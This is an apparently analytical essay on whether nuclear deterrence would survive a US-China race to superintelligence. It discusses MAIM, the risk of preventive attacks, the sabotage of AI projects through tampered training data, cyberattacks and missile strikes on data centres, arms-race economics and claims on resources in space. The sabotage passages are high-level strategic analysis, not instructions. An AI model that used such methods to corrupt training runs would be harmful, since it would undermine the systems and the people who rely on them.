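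One possible guarantee is to build the promise into the AI. In a separate essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could give its AI systems a rule never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any successor that lacks the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint. The laggard would also need some way to verify the rule in a system its rival controlled.

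A laggard with a working nuclear arsenal can threaten the leader before the balance shifts. In the example with a disputed island, the laggard would accept a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep the island and a 60 per cent risk to keep its weapons. If it expected the leader's takeoff to harm it as much as disarmament, it would also accept a 60 per cent risk to stop the takeoff. The laggard's task is also easier if it makes the threat early, when it only has to deter the leader from starting rather than compel it to stop.

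A state has less reason to prevent the takeoff if it expects its nuclear weapons to still work afterwards. If it expects to keep its territory and regime, and to lose only influence that it values at a tenth of what it would lose in a nuclear war, it will accept at most a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent the takeoff. The states with the strongest reason to act early are therefore those that have a reliable arsenal now but doubt that it will stay reliable.

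Even then, a threat to sabotage the project would be easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities over it. The laggard's nuclear weapons can support the threat of sabotage by making the leader cautious about how it retaliates.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to make this threat, which is the basis of the regime they call MAIM. They describe means ranging from spying to open war.

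| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and hack their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Use blackmailed insiders to tamper with training data, or quietly spoil a training run |
| Open cyberattack | Shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete code |
| Physical attack | Fire missiles at data centres or their power stations |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten things unrelated to AI |

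Covert sabotage of a training run can be hard to detect, because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes. A company whose new model turned out weak might never know why. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and carried on, and it had no nuclear weapons to threaten the attackers with.

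Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they think attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still sabotage the site during construction, and spies and hackers could still get in. Rivals would have a motive to attack whether or not the project kept control of its AI, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would give the project power over them. Only one rival would need to find this unacceptable for an attack to happen.

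They do not intend the standoff to last for decades, but to keep it stable in the meantime they want states to make their readiness to attack common knowledge, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would let states avoid attacking ordinary AI services, and might be done by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules.

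Most of their argument for drastic action concerns "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to the leader's will. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries widely while nuclear deterrence still works. But a laggard that faced only subnuclear dominance would have less to lose, and so less reason to fire missiles at another nuclear power. They might reply that the laggard could not tell in advance which of the two was coming.

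### Delaney's three premises

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. He assumes the United States leads and China lags, but says the argument would also apply to other pairs of countries. Russia might have even more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

| Premise | Probability | Best point for it | Best point against it |
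|---|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally | About 70% | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China could not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China would fear retaliation, especially for strikes on American soil |
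| The United States backs down | About 60% | Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | AI development might continue underground or spread across many sites |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that this dynamic delays AI by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the chance that attacks cause one is the product of the first two premises, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that attacks cause such a delay and the United States then gives way. Neither figure includes cases where China's threat works without an attack, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

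The estimates are one analyst's judgement. If each were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent.

In the first premise, "disempower" means either that the Communist Party falls or that China is no longer a great power. Nuclear weapons protect well against the Party's fall, but they do much less to prevent the loss of great-power status, which could happen if the United States outgrew China. Delaney's best point against the premise therefore applies only to the first meaning. But a slow loss of great-power status might provoke China less than a threat to the Party would, and so make the second premise less likely to be true.

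A six-month delay would wipe out a six-month American lead if Chinese AI kept advancing in the meantime. But Delaney warns that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a mutual slowdown.

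### No obvious moment to strike

No single step in AI development marks the start of a bid for dominance as clearly as a missile launch marks the start of an attack. The most natural red line is the point where AI starts to improve itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of that process have arguably begun, because coding agents now do so much of the work of AI engineering. If this is right, the leader has already crossed one version of the line without provoking a war.

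Delaney notes that the United States could also use salami tactics, enlarging its data centres and training runs a little at a time so that no increase stood out. He answers that a vague line can still deter. NATO countries have not told Russia exactly what would make them shoot down one of its jets, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none of them would fire. The laggard could also begin with minor cyberattacks, which would show the leader roughly where the line was. This reply depends on the laggard acting at some point, because the more increases it lets pass, the more reason the leader has to think it will let the next one pass.

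Delaney thinks China's ability to recognise a takeoff would depend on how fast it happened. One that took a few weeks might surprise China completely, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff over months or years would be fast enough to be dangerous but slow enough to notice. He expects Chinese spies to follow developments inside American projects fairly well, but predicting where those developments will lead is much harder. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

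Fearon's other cause of war, private information, also applies here. The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same aircraft over a parade several times so that foreigners would overestimate its air force. AI is even easier to misjudge because nobody can count it like aircraft, and Rendall and colleagues describe current tests of its capabilities as imprecise and often misleading. They also expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it directly. One reader of Delaney's essay thought AI would mostly look like a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses would seem more like the gradual spread of computers through armed forces than the arrival of nuclear weapons.

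The risk of retaliation is the most serious obstacle to physical attacks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Data centres also support the leader's economy and armed forces, so the leader could mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger war. But Ukraine has struck bombers deep inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, perhaps partly because it is too weak to conquer Russia. A state far behind in AI would be in a similar position, so the leader would have little reason to mistake sabotage for the beginning of an invasion. During a crisis over Taiwan, however, the leader might well take an attack on its data centres for the first move in a war.

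### Hidden software and visible factories

Satellites can show how large a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next generation of AI. A laggard will know even less about its rival's progress once companies keep their best models to themselves. An industrial explosion would be much easier to see, because mines, power stations and robot factories take up land and need years to build.

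*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this visibility would prevent a state from gradually pulling ahead, because the losing states would see the result coming and could use force or espionage long before the lead became decisive. But visible growth does not necessarily give rivals an occasion to attack. In the example with blocs of 60 and 40, the leader's share of joint output rises only from 60 to 67 per cent in the first five years, while the laggard's own output grows by half. A government would have trouble persuading its own generals to bomb a rival over those figures.

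Waiting for better evidence makes sabotage less effective. If a leader's industry doubles every d months and an attacker destroys a fraction f of it, the leader needs this long to grow back:

delay = d × log₂(1/(1 − f))

Destroying half of the leader's industry sets the leader back by one doubling time, which is a year if the industry doubles yearly but only a month if it doubles monthly.

| Doubling time of the leader's industry | Share a rival must destroy for a six-month delay |
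|---|---|
| 1 year | 29% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 75% |
| 1 month | 98% |

This calculation assumes that the leader keeps growing at the same rate and that every part of its industry is equally easy to replace. A rival could achieve more by hitting something scarce. But even 29 per cent of a large country's industry means thousands of sites, and destroying them would be indistinguishable from all-out war.

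Software is different because it runs at a few very large sites. Deleting a model achieves little if the leader has copies elsewhere, but destroying the chips could stop progress until they were replaced. That might take years if robots were not yet good enough to speed up construction. An attack would therefore work best early on, when the laggard has the least evidence that it needs to attack. By the time industrial growth had made the need to attack clear, the laggard would have far more to destroy and would probably face better defences.

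A laggard could partly avoid this problem by treating the largest data centres as the threat, whatever they were running. It could then object to something visible before any takeoff began. But the same sites might also serve hospitals and banks, so threatening every large data centre would threaten much of modern commerce. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help if the leader agreed to admit inspectors to its most valuable laboratories.

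### How racing could bring on an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence also implies that rivals have a reason to attack. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, they write, a rival must regard an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack before the project succeeds. The rival might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up fighting.

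If rivals can steal the racing state's research, they keep up and the state gains little from racing, but if they can't, they have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence means, if it kept its progress secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. They argue that rivals' failure to understand would remove the reason for racing, that the project is probably too big to keep secret, and that rivals who thought they could still win would mean a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

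They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will also hold back. Reliable verification could therefore be enough to prevent a race, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They expect verification to work because a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This looks optimistic given Delaney's account of gradual growth and mixed infrastructure.

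The danger they describe depends on superintelligence being able to undermine nuclear retaliation, since they say a lead would not be decisive if deterrence still worked afterwards. Their argument therefore applies best to a laggard that fears losing its ability to retaliate. One that worried only about slow economic decline would have a weaker reason to start a war.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack. They point out that eliminating another country's AI programme may not be feasible, and that cyberattacks might not be enough. But they also note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared losing ground permanently, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think force would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because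 it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

They also question whether the United States and China are both racing. China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American politicians and technology companies. They warn that this talk could persuade China to start racing.

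### A model in which fear of losing speeds up the race

A laggard might decide to race harder instead of attacking. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to show why two rational states might both do this even when they expect the outcome to be terrible. Two states compete to deploy AGI, which is worth V. Deploying it costs I. With probability π it is safe, and the second state gets a share S of its value. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs from going first and from coming second are

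first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Going first is better than going second once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But going first has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, each state deploys AGI at an expected loss because coming second would be worse.

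The table uses invented values, with a deployment cost of 1 and an 80 per cent chance that the AI is safe.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each state (D) | Second state's share (S) | A state deploys once V passes | Deployment pays once V passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 20 | 40% | 6.25 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 45% | 12.5 | 11.4 |

Giving the second state a larger share delays deployment, while making the catastrophe five times worse does not delay it at all. If that share is 45 per cent, neither state has reason to deploy before doing so is worthwhile, and the suicide region disappears.

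Tan sets S at approximately zero because the winner will dominate the loser in every domain, and states that the loser has no credible second strike. Those who expect AI to bring dominance and those who trust nuclear deterrence disagree about whether that is true. If the laggard's arsenal still protects its territory and government, coming second is much less bad than Tan assumes, at least for a government that values independence above all. The assumption is more reasonable for a government that cares mainly about its share of world output. In the example with blocs of 60 and 40, the laggard ends up with 2 per cent of the total, and setting S at 2 per cent raises the first threshold only from 1.25 to 1.3.

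The model also has no option for the second state to sabotage the first. It explains why a laggard might keep racing, but it can't be used to predict whether the laggard would attack.

### What governments have signalled

American statements have mostly been about winning. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". American policy has been less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A state determined to keep its rival permanently behind would be unlikely to do this.

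The US and China began discussing AI more directly in September 2026, when their negotiators raised it during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported those discussions on 21 September. Days later, Xi Jinping visited Washington and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesman later called the talks an "important pathway" but insisted on a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls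 US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The announced topics concern accidents and shared enemies more than dominance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were worth a warning. An obvious candidate would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

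None of this amounts to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage a bid for dominance, and the announcements contain no threat of sabotage. The incident channel might still make sabotage less dangerous, because a government whose data centre had failed could ask its rival what happened before retaliating. But a saboteur might also use the channel to deny responsibility.

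By 11 November 2026, Bessent was saying that the dialogue was established and the incident channel was still being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That could make each country less uncertain about the other's capabilities, but it would not solve the commitment problem, because a test of today's model reveals little about what its owner will do with a much stronger one.

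China may not yet feel it has to act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If he is right, the third of Katzke and Futerman's conditions for avoiding war holds for now, but would stop holding if a takeoff convinced China it had lost.

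## Would a nuclear-armed laggard keep its independence, or only delay losing it?

A laggard that neither sabotages the leader nor catches up has to rely on its arsenal. The weapons may protect its territory and government today, but the leader's technology will keep improving, so the laggard also needs to know how long that protection will last.

### Deterrence as a way to buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give their owner time. On this account, deterrence survived the Cold War partly because weapons improved slowly enough for each side to adjust to the other's advances. In the essay's hypothetical example, the United States obtains a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarines. This gap would have tempted American leaders to strike before the Soviet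 Union could diversify its forces, and Soviet leaders to strike first. A fast takeoff could create a similar situation by putting one state years or decades ahead in military technology.

As long as the leader doubts that an attack would succeed, the laggard can use the time to hide its launchers better or develop new ways to retaliate. These improvements renew the leader's doubts and give the laggard more time. The cycle could continue until technology stopped advancing so quickly, but only if the laggard could invent and build about as fast as the leader found new ways to attack. The essay concludes that the laggard would need its own advanced AI to keep up. Without it, the laggard would eventually lose to the leader's better weapons and greater industrial strength.

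The essay's most optimistic conclusion is about China. It has only about 600 warheads, and its submarines, bombers and land-based missiles are less developed than those of Russia or the United States. But China could use its own AI to automate its factories, help its leaders resist manipulation and design new weapons of mass destruction. Its AI wouldn't have to match America's, as long as China kept the United States too uncertain to attack.

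Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that its economy and armed forces will become obsolete unless another country, such as China, provides it with chips and models. Such help would make Russia dependent on its supplier. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects Russia's armed forces to avoid this dependence by using only openly released models, which he thinks will be several years behind the best.

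According to the essay, the other nuclear states would be the easiest to overcome because they have fewer warheads for a leader to destroy or intercept, and most depend more on imports. Economic decline alone could make them vassals, it predicts. But even a small arsenal can be hard to stop. By the essay's figures, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Some of these states also have nuclear-armed allies. Pimpale notes that a state attacking one NATO member might have to disarm several countries at once, though he is unsure whether Britain and France would fight for the United States.

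These verdicts depend more on AI than on warheads, which is why China comes out safer than Russia. But an old missile can still destroy a city if the AI leader can't find it or shoot it down. Russia would lose its independence only if its weapons could no longer reach their targets, or if the Russian state fell apart while the weapons still worked.

### Two speeds and windows of vulnerability

To judge whether an arsenal will keep working, Winter-Levy compared, in the 80,000 Hours interview, how many months or years AI progress takes to produce an advantage with how long the threatened states take to adapt. A window of vulnerability opens whenever adapting takes longer. That could happen in a fast takeoff, or during slower progress if politics or bureaucracy delayed the laggard's response.

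Such windows have opened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale adds that a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attack, and Winter-Levy said that its advantage at sea never came close to making a splendid first strike possible. To exploit such a window, a leader has to know that every part of the rival's arsenal is vulnerable at the same time.

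The laggard also has to notice the danger before it can adapt. Winter-Levy said that if the United States used AI to extract more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, other states might not realise their mobile launchers had become easier to find. They would have much more warning if the United States filled the oceans with sensors or built huge missile defences.

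A leader that keeps a capability secret cannot use it to threaten a rival, so it can benefit only by attacking. Pimpale thinks that a public build-up might persuade a laggard to give in without a fight, but it would also show the laggard what it had to counter.

### Cheaper weapons and a faster build-up

In June 2026 Pimpale argued that a large AI lead could let the attacker outpace the defender's countermeasures. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and requires AI that can do most of the design, software and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, but not superintelligence.

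Pimpale measures the contest by the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a given amount of spending by the other. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the leader. If the laggard then spent $10 billion on 10,000 more missiles, the leader could counter them with $1 billion of interceptors instead of $100 billion. He thinks past arms races ended partly because both sides found them about equally expensive, whereas this one would become steadily cheaper for the leader.

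His evidence for such savings comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials and technicians. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for nothing, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they are now. For a tenfold reduction, the direct costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

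Pimpale argues that many components could become far cheaper too. A star tracker, the sensor that tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference covers design and testing costs that companies have to recover from a small number of sales, so large savings are plausible for some equipment. But someone would still have to do the physical tests and assemble the weapons, and Pimpale does not assume better robots.

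Defence would be difficult even with cheap interceptors. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 of them in orbit, but at any moment most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. If it takes 1,600 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, 100,000 could stop only about 60 launched together from the same area, and fewer if the missiles accelerated more quickly than the Hwasong-18. Pimpale accepts that stopping an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal would probably remain impossible, but he expects the defences to face only the few dozen missiles that survived a first strike.

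At this point the assumption of a safe arsenal begins to fail. Fearon's auction works only while the laggard can still destroy cities. In Pimpale's scenario, the leader could destroy most of the laggard's weapons and intercept the rest. He estimates that it could reach this position two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. The leader might never have to attack, because the laggard would know that it could. A lead that started with cheaper engineering could end up removing the deterrent that had made the leader cautious.

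### How long nuclear forces take to change

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, give reasons to doubt that a state could respond within two to five years. They write from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They argue that defence planning depends on the pace of weapons building and the pace of scientific progress, which used to match, and that AI will speed up only scientific progress. Even modest changes to existing warheads usually take a decade. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If technology advanced at ten times its ordinary pace, it would make 110 years' worth of progress during the submarine's construction.

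If the leader and the laggard began work on the same day, the window of vulnerability would equal the laggard's time to adapt minus the leader's time to build. The table uses both ends of Pimpale's estimate and assumes the laggard relies on only one countermeasure.

| The laggard's countermeasure | Time to put it in place | Window if the leader needs 2 years | Window if the leader needs 5 years |
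|---|---|---|---|
| Netting and decoys | Months | None | None |
| A crash programme like Polaris | 4 years | 2 years | None |
| Changes to existing warheads | 10 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| A submarine built at the Columbia pace | 11 years | 9 years | 6 years |

The United States began developing Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, in 1956 and sent it on its first patrol in 1960. China has built or nearly finished about 350 missile silos since around 2020. A frightened government can therefore build much faster than the United States is building the Columbia submarines. The American delays also come partly from choosing to replace old submarines carefully in peacetime. Generous and colleagues have an interest in stressing the danger, since they recommend a large new computing facility for laboratories like their own.

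Fielding countermeasures quickly would not help the laggard if the leader could defeat each one as soon as it appeared. Pimpale expects the state with better AI to manage this, because it could revise its designs much more quickly. Winter-Levy thinks the defender often doesn't need equally advanced technology, because even netting over roads can leave the attacker unsure about a few launchers.

Generous and colleagues suggest that the United States could protect its deterrent by keeping many different means of retaliation ready, including weapons it has developed but never deployed. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve its ability to retaliate, though they warn of a destabilising arms race. This supports the view that a state with advanced AI can keep renewing its deterrent. A laggard without advanced AI would have to rely mostly on methods the leader already knew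 about.

One such method is for a country to detonate salted bombs, which are designed to produce heavy fallout, on its own territory. Pimpale estimates that enough of these bombs might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the leading country, depending on how well it had prepared. They would do far more damage to the country that used them than to the leader, because most of the fallout would land near the explosion. A laggard with no AI could keep this as a crude last resort, but few of its citizens would want it, and the threat would weaken as the leader stockpiled food and built shelters.

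### The collapse of the Soviet Union

A working nuclear arsenal cannot save a state from internal collapse. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses the Soviet Union as its precedent. The United States could more easily afford a long arms race, and the essay argues that the resulting economic pressure contributed to the Soviet Union's political collapse. It infers that a state may be able to prevail just by outgrowing and outlasting its rival.

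The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 even though it had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads and no foreign army had attacked it. Economic strain was part of the reason. Its economy was at most about half the size of the American one, yet by American estimates it spent around 15 per cent of its output on defence in the 1980s, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. Growth had slowed since the 1970s, and the price of oil, its main source of foreign currency, fell by about half in 1986. These problems helped convince Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, that the country needed reform and a less expensive relationship with the West.

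But the strain did not make collapse inevitable. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on its military for decades, and American intelligence found no great surge in its defence spending to match Ronald Reagan's build-up. In 1985 its economy was stagnating but not yet collapsing. The acute crisis came after Gorbachev had loosened central control without creating a working market.

He also allowed competitive elections and declined to use force to save the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989. Nationalist movements and the Russian republic's government under Boris Yeltsin then took power from the Soviet leadership. After hardliners failed to seize power in August 1991, the Soviet leadership had little authority left, and in December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. North Korea's government, by contrast, survived a famine in the 1990s without allowing a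 comparable political opening. Economic failure can give rulers a reason to change course, but the outcome depends greatly on what they choose to do.

Nuclear weapons could not help the Soviet leadership because the danger came from its own citizens and republics, which deterrence does not cover. A country leading in AI might try to increase such internal threats to a rival through propaganda or economic pressure. However, the American government did not plan the Soviet break-up and was nervous about it. In a speech in Kyiv in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned against "suicidal nationalism". Later that year, Congress approved money to help secure Soviet nuclear weapons. A country leading in AI might be just as reluctant to see a nuclear-armed rival collapse, because nobody could be sure who would end up with its weapons.

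After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia kept about three quarters of the Soviet land and half the population, and it took over the permanent seat on the UN Security Council. By 1996 it had gathered all the Soviet nuclear weapons onto its territory. No foreign power occupied Russia or chose its government.

As the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia lost mostly influence and wealth. The Soviet alliance in eastern Europe disappeared, the 14 other republics became independent, and Russian output fell by roughly 40 per cent during the 1990s. NATO admitted three former Soviet allies in 1999 and the Baltic states in 2004, despite Russian objections. The Soviet state ceased to exist, but Russia, the nuclear-armed state that replaced it, kept its independence and recovered enough to invade Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

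A country that lost an AI race might find recovery harder than Russia did after the Soviet collapse. Russia could buy modern technology and sell oil to a growing world economy, and the American economy was only several times larger than its own. Davidson imagines a leader with about a hundred times everyone else's output. But the laggard's people might be more willing than Soviet citizens were to tolerate a government that was losing the contest. Soviet citizens could see their living standards stagnating while the West's improved, whereas the laggard's people might be getting richer quickly.

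### Making a temporary lead permanent in space

A laggard that avoided collapse might hope to recover later. Davidson accepts in Forethought's essay that a lead gained through superexponential growth could be temporary, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and other countries would then catch up. He argues that the leader could keep its lead by taking resources that nobody yet owns.

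Some of these are on Earth, such as those in the high seas, but the largest by far are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson reasons that capturing all of the Sun's energy could increase output about a billionfold if there were enough raw materials. Suppose the United States produced 90 per cent of world output when this became possible and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Other countries could eventually copy its technology, but they would have few resources left to use it on. The United States might then also be the first to reach resources beyond the solar system.

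The laggard could lose this way without giving up any land. Russia covers about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface. If it kept all its land but got nothing in space, it would receive less than 3 per cent of a billionth of the Sun's energy.

Davidson is unsure whether the race for space would be winner-takes-all. By default, a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, particularly if others resisted because they expected it to dominate them once it had more. It might reduce their resistance with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, although the commitment problem makes such a promise difficult. Being first might also bring a large advantage. If it doesn't, a race for space could at most make an existing lead permanent.

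The size of that advantage depends on how fast industry in space could grow. Suppose two equally capable countries expand until they have claimed all the resources, but one starts six months earlier. If their space industries double every year, the first country ends up with about 59 per cent of the resources. If they double every month, it gets about 98 per cent. The calculation ignores distance and assumes that neither country obstructs the other, but it shows how a short head start could permanently give one country most of the resources.

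The main legal obstacle is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which the United States, Russia and China all belong. It forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. But governments disagree about whether this ban covers extracted materials. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they mine in space, and specifies that this is not a claim of sovereignty. A leader could use the same reasoning to justify mining on a vast scale. The treaty has no enforcement body, and a member can leave a year after giving notice.

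A laggard could still object by citing a treaty the leader had signed, and other countries might support it. Backing the objection with a nuclear threat would be harder, because a government is unlikely to convince anyone that it would sacrifice its own cities over an asteroid mine that takes nothing it currently uses. The leader could also use salami tactics, adding one mine or solar collector at a time.

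The leader's calculation might weaken the laggard's position further. In the inequality G > p × C, a billionfold increase in output could make G very large for a government that cared about the distant future. C would also fall as the leader moved its industry off the Earth. But the leader might give the laggard a share, since even 1 per cent of the solar system would be worth millions of times more than all present output.

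Threatening the leader's access to space would be more credible than threatening its cities, because a laggard could carry out the threat without killing millions of people. It could attack launch sites with conventional missiles, or explode a nuclear weapon in space, as the United States did 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962. The radiation from that explosion disabled several satellites. Like preventive sabotage of AI projects, the threat would be most useful early on, because it would work only while the leader still depended on rockets and on satellites close to the Earth.

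A laggard might trade away its claims. Pimpale expects a leader to ask for them in a treaty, perhaps in return for better trade terms. The claims would seem abstract to the negotiators, but he thinks giving them up would make the laggard irrelevant in the long run. He still expects the laggard to do better by accepting, because a leader that is pulling ahead can demand more every year.

### Three ways the contest could end

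These arguments lead to three different outcomes.

- **Control over everyone.** The leader can impose its will on every state, including those with nuclear weapons, because it can disarm them or has taken control of their governments.
- **Control over all but nuclear holdouts.** The leader dictates to states without nuclear weapons, but the holdouts remain independent and can still trade, form alliances and develop their own technology.
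- **Holdouts with little influence.** The nuclear states keep their territory and governments, but the leader has nearly all of the world's output and perhaps most of space. Little that they do affects anyone else.

Only control over everyone clearly meets Bostrom's definition. A leader that controlled all but the holdouts would fall short because some governments could still refuse its demands. This is less clear if the holdouts have little influence, since the leader would not govern them but might not need anything from them either. EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require being safe from existing and future attacks. A leader would not meet that standard if a holdout could still destroy its cities.

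However, Bostrom's definition is about what an actor could achieve, so the leader's next steps also matter. Unless the holdouts could keep renewing their weapons, a leader with 99 per cent of world output that could build defences to make those weapons useless would arguably already have a decisive strategic advantage, even if the defences took ten years to build. If the holdouts had little influence, the leader would probably pass Pimpale's easier test, since it could keep its technology ahead of theirs.

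Delaney separates whether a leader could win from how much it would lose in doing so. He defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as having a negligible chance of failing to achieve one's objectives against any adversary. An "overwhelming strategic advantage" would also let the leader achieve them with negligible losses. A state that was certain to defeat China but expected to lose several cities would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one. It would also meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which doesn't include losses.

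The distinction explains how a laggard could keep its independence even after the leader became able to take it away. Delaney points out that disempowering China might divert resources from the leader's own rapid growth and deprive it of the benefits of trade. If some Chinese weapons survived, American cities would also be at risk. A leader already getting nearly everything it wanted might reasonably leave the rival alone. But Delaney also notes that the leader might fear the rival would catch up one day, and decide to weaken it first. If the leader took most of the resources in space, it would have less reason for that fear, because the rival would have no realistic way to catch up.

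The laggard's safety would become less certain as the leader became able to defeat it with fewer losses. Pimpale suggests that a leader could bind itself by placing advanced missile designs or AI models in escrow, for release to the laggard if the leader broke a treaty. The release would restore the laggard's ability to do the leader serious damage. This would work only if the escrow were beyond the leader's reach, the designs were recent enough to threaten the leader, and the laggard had the factories to build them.
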